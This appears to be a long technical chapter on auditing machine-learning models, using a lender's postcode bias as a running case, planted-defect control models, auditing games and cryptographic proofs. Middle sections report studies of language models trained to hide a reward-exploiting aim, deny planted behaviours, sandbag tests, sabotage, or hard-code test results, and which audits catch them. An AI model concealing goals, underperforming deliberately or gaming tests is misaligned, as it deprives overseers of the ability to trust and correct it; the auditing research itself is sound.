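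Second, the auditor and the lender agree on how many queries the auditor can make and whether it gets access to gradients, parameters or training data. They should settle this before any results come in, or the lender could refuse the access needed to investigate the first worrying result. Access is too narrow if it leaves the auditor with a claim that no permitted test can check. For example, outputs alone can show that postcode changes some decisions, but they can't prove that it never does unless the auditor can try every possible application.

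### Choosing two methods

Any extraction method can be wrong with no visible sign, so the third step is to choose two methods that tend to go wrong in different cases. LIME and KernelSHAP are a poor pair because both fit a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered inputs. A decision tree and a search for sufficient explanations are a better pair. The tree tends to miss rules that affect few people. The search uses a verifier, which finds rare cases as easily as common ones but covers only a stated range. If the tree shows only debt and a minimal sufficient set contains postcode, the auditor has to find out why before going on.

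| Method | Access | Type of model | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Outputs to check one, usually gradients to find one | Mostly classifiers | This change alters this decision |
| ECCCo | Logits and gradients | Neural-network classifiers | What the classifier associates with a class |
| Sufficient explanation | Full parameters | Small and medium networks | These features fix this decision within a range |
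| LIME or SHAP | Outputs | Almost any, best with tables | A feature's share of one output, under stated assumptions |
| Surrogate tree | Outputs and a dataset | Classifiers | Approximate rules for the whole model |
| Self-explanation | Outputs | Language models | A lead to test |
| Natural language autoencoder | Full parameters | Language models | A lead to test |
| Changing internal features | Full parameters | Language models | This internal feature affects the output |
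| Editing prompts | Outputs, many samples | Language models | This part of the prompt affects the output |

### Building control models

The fourth step is to run both methods on two more models, a clean one and one with the defect planted in it. A method raises false alarms if it flags postcode in the clean model, and it would probably miss a real defect if it misses the planted one. The ECCCo comparison of classifiers did not include a model with a planted defect.

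Controls need checking too. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image classifiers by adding a mark, such as a hospital tag, to all the training images of one class $j$. They then measured how often adding the mark to an image $x$, to give $\tilde x$, switched the classifier's answer to that class:

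$$\text{score} = P\big(f(\tilde x)=j \ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big).$$

A classifier counted as defective if it scored above 0.85, and as clean only if it scored below 0.1 for every mark and every class. The lender's auditor can run the same check by swapping postcodes on both controls.

Skipping the check that a model actually shows its planted behaviour can spoil an audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released a collection of language models with planted behaviours, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the smaller ones. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right.

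The clean control model should also share the side effects of the training that produced the defective model. In Treutlein and colleagues' sabotage game, even the clean models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. If the clean models had behaved as well as the released ones, the auditor could have identified all three saboteurs by their general misbehaviour, and the game would have shown much less.

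### Scoring, comparing and confirming

Fifth, the auditor scores the explanations for faithfulness on all three models, using a test that suits the claim and can distinguish the models. For example, the tree that used only debt and income matched 98% of the lender's decisions, and it would match 100% of the decisions of a clean classifier without the postcode rule. The auditor would have to measure fidelity by postcode to tell the lender's model from the clean one.

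The sixth step is to compare the reasons with a standard set in advance. The auditor might allow debt and income, forbid postcode and bank branch, and decide how to treat years at the current address. Without such a list, the auditor can easily excuse whatever the explanation shows. If many of the reasons aren't on the list, the standard was incomplete, and the auditor should report which items were added later.

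Seventh, the auditor changes only the suspected cause. For the lender, this is the postcode swap, repeated with an ordinary postcode for comparison. If the suspect postcode produces no extra refusals, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may be able to use another feature instead, as with the three bytes in Trustee's tree for VPN traffic.

The final verdict should state whether the auditor found the defect, how sure they are, and which defects and inputs the audit didn't cover. In the sabotage game, the auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each clean model. The automated auditing agent's overall report and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the few damning ones. The human auditor found those by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

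### From a flag to a probability

Control models also let an auditor work out how much a result should change their mind. Suppose a method flags 12 of 15 defective models and 3 of 15 clean ones. The likelihood ratio compares how often it flags each kind:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{12/15}{3/15} = 4.$$

A flag multiplies the odds that a model is defective by 4. Suppose also that 10% of the models an auditor examines are defective. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 models.

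| | Defective | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Of the 260 flagged models, 80 are defective, so a flag raises the probability that a model is defective from 10% to about 31%. Without a flag, the probability falls to 20 in 740, or about 2.7%. Most flagged models are clean even though the method is right 80% of the time, because there are nine times as many clean models as defective ones. The result depends heavily on how common defects are. If only 1% of models were defective, a flag would raise the probability to about 4%.

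Fifteen models of each kind is also a very small sample. If the method had flagged one more clean model, the likelihood ratio would be 3 and the probability after a flag would be 25%. If it had flagged one fewer, they would be 6 and 40%. A rough 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 1.4 to 11, so the probability could be anywhere from about 14% to 56% after a flag, and from about 1% to 7% without one.

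Real experiments are often this small. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, trained pairs of image classifiers. In each pair, one classifier labeled any picture with a red triangle in the corner as a truck. Auditors using Integrated Gradients identified the defective classifier in 11 of 15 pairs, and auditors comparing the networks' internal representations did so in 9 of 15. Random guessing would get at least 11 right about 6% of the time and at least 9 right about 30% of the time.

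A second method can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. If both methods have a likelihood ratio of 4 and both flag a model, the two flags together raise the odds sixteenfold, and the second raises the probability from 31% to 64%. If the methods always make the same mistakes, the second flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 31%. The auditor can estimate which case is closer to the truth by counting how often both methods are wrong about the same control.

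For the lender, a flag is mainly a reason to swap postcodes and see whether the decisions change. If every approval becomes a refusal, little doubt remains. The calculation matters more when there is no flag to follow up, or when the suspected defect is something like a hidden aim, which an auditor can't simply remove from the input.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

Experiments can test whether explanations help auditors find real defects. Adebayo and colleagues studied the hardest case, in which the auditor has no reason to suspect a shortcut. Their classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, examined knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The planted shortcuts were a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

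Heat maps highlighted the tag in both defective and clean classifiers. The researchers scored each map's similarity to one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Across four kinds of heat map and three tasks, maps of defective classifiers scored between 0.47 and 0.88, and maps of clean ones between 0.41 and 0.81. For dog breeds, maps of the plain gradients matched the tag slightly better in the clean classifier than in the defective one. An auditor without a clean classifier for comparison would have taken those maps as proof of a shortcut. No method reliably revealed the blur.

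In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. SmoothGrad averages heat maps over noisy copies of an image, TCAV measures how much a concept the user names affects the output, and influence functions list the training images that most affected the output. The table gives the median ratings.

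| What people saw | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the defective classifier from 4 to 3, meaning people hesitated but didn't reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. Influence functions made people equally lukewarm about the clean classifier, so they didn't help anyone tell the two apart.

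These 2022 results cover older explanation methods, and only on images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But the study with people is still a good reason to write down suspected defects first. An auditor who suspects that the model uses postcode can test for it directly, but might otherwise see the evidence and still approve the model.

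### A hidden objective

Language models are harder to audit because developers can train them to conceal a defect. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this for the auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how they taught a version of Claude about 52 invented biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They trained it to pursue high scores by exploiting such biases and then to hide this aim when questioned.

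The three teams that found the model's hidden aim had its parameters and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. One successful method was to have the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to hide the aim only when speaking as the assistant. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that were active when the model was exploiting a bias.

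Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on access to the training data. That is plausible, but the team that failed had neither the data nor the parameters, so the game can't show which of them mattered. A later experiment suggests that both do. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game, and interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. An auditor with a natural language autoencoder later reached about the single agent's rate on a similar model, without access to the training data. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on a new one.

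Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the defective model from Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting it to write the user's message, or to complete a description of the assistant, now revealed almost nothing. They found an internal feature that was active where the model exploited a bias, but they don't know whether it would have helped an auditor. They already knew what was wrong with the model when they looked for the feature, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that success under those conditions is weak evidence that a method would work for an auditor who doesn't know.

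The game had only one model, which was defective, so it also gives no information about false alarms, which can be severe. In a different game, where some models had learned to underperform on tests deliberately, the auditors gave all three clean models more than a 90% chance of being defective, according to *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post on the Alignment Forum.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

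AuditBench lets researchers compare tools on many defects. Its main collection has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All had further training, by one of two methods, to make them deny it.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and set of tools.

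| Tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Activations altered to promote honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but without the helper they did no better than chat alone. The five tools that use internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in denial. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

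Explanations of a model's internals sometimes helped the agent substantially. One model opposed AI regulation but showed this only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But two of the tools with a helper, which only query the model, reached 15 of 16, so an auditor without access to the internals would have done as well.

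An auditing agent can also fail to use a helpful explanation. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions after seeing them. Altering activations to promote honesty caused a different problem. The altered models produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated. A stronger agent might handle both problems better.

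None of these percentages can be used to calculate the likelihood ratio. All 56 models are defective, so they can't be used to measure the false alarm rate, and an agent that succeeds may still have made nine wrong accusations. To calculate the ratio with AuditBench, an auditor would have to add clean models and ask for one verdict on each model.

### How the defect got there

Planted defects may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles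 and three other tools that read or alter activations.

Success depended heavily on how the quirk got into the model. Activation oracles identified it in 41.1% of attempts on average, but in only 10.8% for models in which the researchers had blended the quirk into an ordinary stage of training. The researchers also trained 96 more models to imitate the answers of a model with the quirk, and for most of these the average was 16.3%. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps.

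No simple rule predicted which models would be hard to audit. Mixing in unrelated training data made a quirk clearly harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons and clearly easier in two others, although researchers had expected it to hide the quirk. Rankings also changed between quirks and between base models. The tools generally did best when they could compare the model with its original version, which an auditor of a real system often doesn't have.

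Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the damage done by planting a defect is also related to what an audit reveals. They built 163 models with one of three clinical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit them. Models biased by race revealed more about the bias when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models biased by gender revealed less when they had kept more of their ability to chat. These correlations are moderate and don't prove that the damage caused the difference, but they suggest that a clumsily planted defect can make an audit method look either better or worse than it is.

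Their remedy is to move the planted model partway back towards the original by averaging the two sets of parameters:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}.$$

In one model with an age bias, lowering $q$ as far as 0.8 left the bias about as strong, while the model's other abilities moved back towards those of the original. Wang and colleagues also recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which did less damage than training on example answers alone. Szablewski and colleagues advise testing each tool on models made in many ways. It seems prudent for an audit to report the lowest detection rate among those ways as well as the average.

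The earlier calculation shows why. Activation oracles did about 2.5 times worse on the imitating models than on those trained directly. Suppose a real defect were harder to find than the planted ones by the same factor. The method would then flag 32% of defective models instead of 80%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1.6 if false alarms stayed at 20%. A flag would raise the probability of a defect from 10% to only 15%. The absence of a flag would lower it to 8.6%, so a model that passed the audit would be almost as likely to be defective as an unaudited one.

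## Checking explanations supplied by an owner who may not be honest

An auditor can't always extract explanations independently. For example, a lender may keep its classifier secret and hand over only its decisions, each with an explanation generated by the lender's software. If the lender is honest, these explanations can save the auditor a lot of work.

### What honest explanations save

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to a given feature. A model is sensitive to postcode, for example, if two applications that differ only in postcode can get different decisions. The auditor knows what type of model the owner uses but not its parameters. For each input the auditor submits, the owner returns the decision and a truthful explanation.

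Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.01% do, the auditor needs about 30,000.

For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough. Such a classifier approves an applicant $x$ when $w^\top x+b$ is positive, where $w$ holds the weights of the features. The shortest straight line from a refused applicant to an approval runs in the direction of $w$, so the nearest counterfactual $x'$ satisfies

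$$x'-x = k\,w \quad\text{for some } k>0.$$

Suppose the weights are 2 for income, −1 for debt and 0.5 for a numerical postcode score. The counterfactual then raises income by $2k$, lowers debt by $k$ and raises the postcode score by $0.5k$. If the postcode score had stayed the same, its weight would be zero. This inference holds only for straight-line distance. With the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended, the counterfactual could leave the postcode score unchanged even if the classifier used it.

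Anchors are rules such as "income below €20,000 and debt above €10,000", chosen so that nearly everyone who fits the rule gets the same decision. They are less dependable because an honest anchor may cover only applicants far from the decision boundary, and the auditor then learns no more from it than from the decision. In the worst case, the number of queries the auditor needs grows with the number of features, as it does without explanations. Typical anchors did better on a dataset about adults' incomes, where they let the auditor estimate the weights more accurately with fewer than half the queries.

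For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. If the path doesn't test postcode, the auditor changes a value that it does test, to see what is on another branch. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages for the deepest trees tested were far lower.

| Dataset | Feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
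|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Finding a feature on a path shows that the tree tests it, but both branches could end in the same decision. A pair of applications that differ only in that feature and get different decisions proves that the feature matters.

These savings also depend on knowing how simple the model is. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other inputs that the decision alone doesn't rule out. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, then SHAP scores, anchors that allow exceptions, and counterfactuals that may not be the nearest are all uninformative. A deep enough tree can agree with the explanation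 on a tiny part of the input space and do anything elsewhere. Pooling any finite number of explanations doesn't help, at least if the anchors don't overlap.

An anchor without exceptions remains informative, and so does a counterfactual known to be the nearest, because each guarantees that the model makes the same decision throughout a region. However, the search methods used in practice rarely guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest.

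This definition is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. An explanation could still make some models much less likely, which Günther and colleagues leave to future work. But an auditor who wants a guarantee should ask for both the explanations and a limit on the model's complexity, such as a maximum tree depth.

### When the owner may lie

Researchers have shown that a model's owner can make common explanation tools give reassuring output. A lender has a motive to do this because a refused applicant could use an honest explanation as evidence of discrimination. A legal duty to give accurate reasons deters this only if someone can check whether the reasons are accurate.

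In *XAudit*, Yadav and colleagues point out that if the owner answers every query with a model other than the one being audited, the auditor can't detect it from the answers. They suggest that the owner could give the audited model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

Checking is easier if the decisions are real and only the explanations may be false. The auditor can submit a counterfactual as a new application to check whether it gets the other decision. The one-query audit also depends on there being no closer counterfactual, which is much harder to confirm.

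To check an anchor, the auditor can sample applicants who fit the rule and count how many get the stated decision. Measuring that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples by the paper's formula. Testing the model on about 300 random pairs would probably show whether postcode changes the decision in 1% of cases. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors who expect lies to ignore the anchors and test the model directly.

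### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

Refused applicants usually can't submit made-up applications, but they can compare their refusal letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what a group of users or an outside auditor can learn from a random sample of people and the decisions and explanations they received.

They treat a local explanation of a classifier $f$ at an input $x$ as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$. The region $R_x$ contains $x$, and the simple rule $g_x$ is supposed to match the classifier throughout that region. For an anchor, the region is a box and the rule gives every input in it the same decision. LIME and gradient methods implicitly give a linear rule for a small region around $x$.

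The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision, where $\mu$ is the distribution of applicants:

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\ \big|\ x'\in R_x\big].$$

Suppose the explanation is that the lender refuses everyone with an income below €20,000 and debts above €10,000. If the lender in fact approves 5 of every 100 such people, the local loss is 5%.

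The auditor then picks a threshold $\gamma$ for an unacceptable local loss. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanations reach it:

$$L_\gamma=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[L(x)\geq\gamma\big].$$

If $\gamma$ is 10% and 3% of applicants receive explanations with a local loss of at least 10%, the explainability loss is 3%. An average of the local losses would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

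How hard the explainability loss is to estimate depends on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of applicants in any of the regions. Let $\epsilon$ be the error the auditor will tolerate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing procedure and almost any distribution of applicants, there are a classifier and a set of explanations that defeat the auditor at least a third of the time if the sample size $n$ satisfies

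$$n\ \leq\ \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. They also give a procedure that always succeeds with high probability, using a sample of about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It splits the sample in two and checks the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other. In both formulas, the sample size grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so halving the smallest region about doubles the number of people the auditor needs.

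### How quickly a region empties

Suppose applicants are spread evenly over the range of every feature, and a region covers 0.2 of the range of each feature it restricts. With $d$ restricted features, the region contains $0.2^d$ of all applicants.

| Features restricted | Share of applicants in the region | Sample needed to expect one other person in it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3,125 |
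| 10 | About 1 in 10 million | About 10 million |
| 20 | About 1 in 100 trillion | About 100 trillion |

One other person is far too few to estimate a local loss. With ten features, an auditor would need hundreds of millions of applicants to see a few dozen people in the region, and with twenty, the auditor would need more applicants than there are people on Earth.

Real applicants cluster together, so a region may contain more of them than this calculation suggests. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that the problem can also occur when people aren't spread evenly. In their example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, an explanation that applies a linear rule within a ball is either wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all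 the data. With 20 features, that limit is less than one billionth of the data.

The first row of the table is more encouraging, because an anchor that restricts only three features covers about 80 people in a pool of 10,000 applicants, which is enough for a rough check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also think anchors can be auditable for data with few features, but not for images.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average decision in the neighbourhood of each input, which is what an auditor of anchors needs. It shows that the difficulty depends on how many separate neighbourhoods there are, so the size of the smallest region isn't always the best guide. Let $\alpha$ be the size of the largest group of people in which nobody is in anybody else's region. The paper proves that the share of people whose regions contain at most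 $\lambda$ of the population is no more than $2\lambda\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 10, for example, at most 2% of applicants can have regions that contain 0.1% of applicants or less.

A lender that explains all its decisions with the same few broad rules is much easier to audit than one that writes a separate narrow rule for each applicant. A regulator could require every explanation to cover a minimum share of applicants, which would make lies easier to catch. But broad rules may fit a complicated classifier badly.

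### What applicants and regulators can conclude

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model's explanations are trustworthy. They are right about guarantees, but loan applicants, for example, can still expose a false explanation by comparing the letters in which a lender explains its decisions. If the lender tells one applicant that it refuses everyone below a certain income, a single approved applicant below that income disproves the claim. Finding no such person proves very little when almost no applicants have incomes that low.

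Their lower bound applies to the worst case, so a particular lender may be easier to audit, although the auditor can't know this in advance. The bound also assumes that the auditor sees only a random sample. An auditor who can submit invented applications can create realistic applicants in a small region instead of waiting for one to turn up there. This is a strong reason for a regulator to insist on choosing its own queries.

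The theorem also doesn't cover SHAP or other methods based on Shapley values, which don't specify a region or a rule for it. These methods are no easier to trust, because applicants can't check a SHAP score by comparing decisions. A low explainability loss is only a minimum requirement, since explanations that match the model closely can still mislead, as in the bail experiment.

### Proving that the owner ran the explanation method

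Cryptography offers a way to check an explanation without other people's data. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built *ExpProof*, a system that lets a bank prove to a customer that it computed an explanation correctly, without revealing its model.

The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters. This is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the parameters, but the bank can't later produce different ones that match it. The model's architecture is public, and the settings of the explanation method are either public or part of the commitment.

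When a customer applies, the bank sends the decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank computed the explanation with the agreed method and the secret parameters it had committed to, without revealing anything else about those parameters. The bank therefore can't use one model for decisions and another for explanations.

The method is LIME, in several versions adapted so that proofs require less computation. LIME's output depends on random samples around the customer's data, so the bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the samples so that neither side can choose them. To verify LIME's linear formula, the proof checks that the bank's solution is close enough to the best possible one, which takes less work than fitting the formula again.

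One version, BorderLIME, looks for a nearby point with a different decision and explains the model there. This avoids the uninformative result that LIME gives when every sample gets the same decision.

| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the bank to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time for the customer to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

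These times are for one way of sampling. Across all the versions of standard LIME, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. A lender could spend that long on each refusal. But the neural networks in the tests had only two layers of 16 units, with fewer than a thousand parameters in total. The lender's classifier has a few million, and the experiments don't show how long a proof for it would take.

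ExpProof proves that the bank ran LIME correctly, but this doesn't make LIME's output faithful. It would have certified even the LIME explanations that did badly in Burger's test. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that ExpProof can't detect a model whose owner trained it to produce innocent-looking explanations. Ruling that out would require a further proof about how the owner trained the model.

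### When a valid certificate misleads

Other cryptographic schemes certify that a secret model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that such certificates can be mathematically valid and still give little evidence about the model in use. Most of them prove only how the model behaves on the auditor's dataset. If the owner knows that dataset before committing to a model, good results on it may not carry over to new cases. In one experiment, a model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but was right on less than 30% of new cases from the same population.

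Six of the nine published schemes in the study were at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because the papers proposed using public datasets or didn't say when the owner sees the audit data. The cryptography was sound. The study didn't test ExpProof, which has no audit dataset and produces a proof for each customer's own application. In that respect, ExpProof resembles the two schemes in the study that check the model continuously while it is in use, both of which resisted the problem.

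The remedy is for the owner to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh data. Suppose a lender claims that its classifier is wrong about at most 5% of applicants. After the lender commits, the auditor draws 10,000 new cases and passes the classifier if it is wrong on at most 7% of them. By Luck and colleagues' formula, a classifier with a true error rate above 9% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The auditor usually can't reuse these cases, because the lender has now seen them. The remedy doesn't work for certificates of private training, because the owner chooses the training data.

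Evaluating fresh data can take a lot of work, especially if experts have to judge each answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of that work to an owner they don't trust. In the simplest version, the auditor specifies a random set of cases, the owner reports the result for each, and the auditor rechecks a few at random. To distinguish rates that differ by $g$, the owner has to evaluate on the order of $1/g^2$ cases and the auditor only $1/g$. For a difference of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 and 100 cases, respectively, ignoring constant factors.

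The method works for any claim about how often something happens, so it could cover an explanation's fidelity or the share of decisions that change when the postcode does. With real applicants, the auditor still has to collect all the cases, and the method reduces only the number to evaluate. Artificial applicants don't have to be collected, but the result may not hold for real ones. The method also assumes that the owner can't change the model during the audit, which a commitment is meant to ensure.

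### Certificates or direct access

A certificate covers only the property it was designed to check. But an auditor who has the lender's parameters doesn't need to trust the lender's explanations, because they can choose the explanation method, search for minimal sufficient sets with a verifier, swap postcodes and follow up anything suspicious.

| What the owner provides | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
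|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations for random applicants | Contradictions, and error rates if the regions are large | Explanations that cover few people |
| Answers to the auditor's own queries | Whether a chosen change alters a decision | Whether the answers come from the model in use |
| A commitment and a proof for each explanation | That the owner ran the agreed method on the committed model | Whether the method is faithful and the model is sound |
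| Full parameters | Whatever the auditor's own methods can show | Whether these are the parameters in use |

Lenders object to giving auditors direct access because the model is a valuable secret, although auditors can work on the lender's machines without taking a copy. Even with direct access, the lender could show the auditor one model and use another on its customers. Cryptography addresses this problem well.

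The two routes therefore work better together. The lender commits to its classifier, and an auditor with full access checks that the parameters match the commitment before examining them. Each applicant then receives a proof that the decision came from the classifier the auditor examined. The lender has to repeat the process whenever it retrains the classifier, because the new parameters won't match the old commitment.

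## Retraining a model after its explanations expose a fault

In the two-feature lending example, the faithful counterfactual (6, 1) showed that the classifier associated approval with an extremely high income. A faithful explanation of a faulty model should look bad, so the remedy is to change the model. If the lender instead switched to an explanation method that offers (2.5, 2.5), which resembles real approved applicants, the explanations would look better, but the classifier would treat every applicant as before.

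### Penalising reliance on the wrong features

An early way to do this was to tell the model during training which features to ignore. In Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, a person marks the irrelevant features of each training input, setting $A_{nd}=1$ if feature $d$ of input $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then adds a penalty on the model's gradients for the marked features:

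$$\lambda \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. The penalty restored the accuracy to about that level.

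Ross and colleagues reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a model, constraining them should change its behaviour too. But a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change to the input, and later work found only a weak link between improving a model's explanations and improving its behaviour. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on medical images to ignore regions that experts considered irrelevant. This helped when the test images differed from the training images, but the networks whose heat maps improved most did not reliably generalise best.

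Other researchers changed how people give corrections or what the penalty measures. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), people correct a model's explanations during training, and the model learns from counterexamples or the 2017 penalty. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) also train the model to give stable explanations, and report 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods.

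A November 2026 experiment shows that explanations can improve without the model improving much. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and planted a shortcut: a coloured square, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. Penalties on attributions raised the share of the attribution that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images with a random shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the clothes removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothes.

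The lender can do the equivalent of removing the background by deleting the postcode, or shuffling it among applicants, and retraining the model. This is probably the best first repair when the auditor can name the fault, provided the lender does the same with bank branch and other stand-ins for postcode.

### Counterfactual training

A fault like the one at (6, 1) is harder to repair this way, because income is a legitimate feature and the classifier has only learned an odd picture of who deserves a loan. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, address this kind of fault by generating counterfactuals throughout training and using real data to correct the model. Nobody has to say in advance what is wrong. Each round of training works like this:

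1. The software picks some training inputs at random. It gives each one a target class $y^+$, different from the class the model currently predicts, and a real example $x^+$ of that class.
2. A counterfactual generator, usually ECCCo, changes each input step by step until the model gives the target class a high enough probability. The result is a mature counterfactual, $x'_{\text{CE}}$.
3. The software also saves an unfinished version, $x'_{\text{AE}}$. This is the last one in which no feature has moved by more than a small limit.
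4. The model's parameters $\theta$ change to reduce the following total, averaged over the inputs:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda_{\text{div}}\big[\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+,y^+)-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x'_{\text{CE}},y^+)\big]+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\ell(x'_{\text{AE}},y)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\big[\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+,y^+)^2+\mathcal{E}_\theta(x'_{\text{CE}},y^+)^2\big].$$

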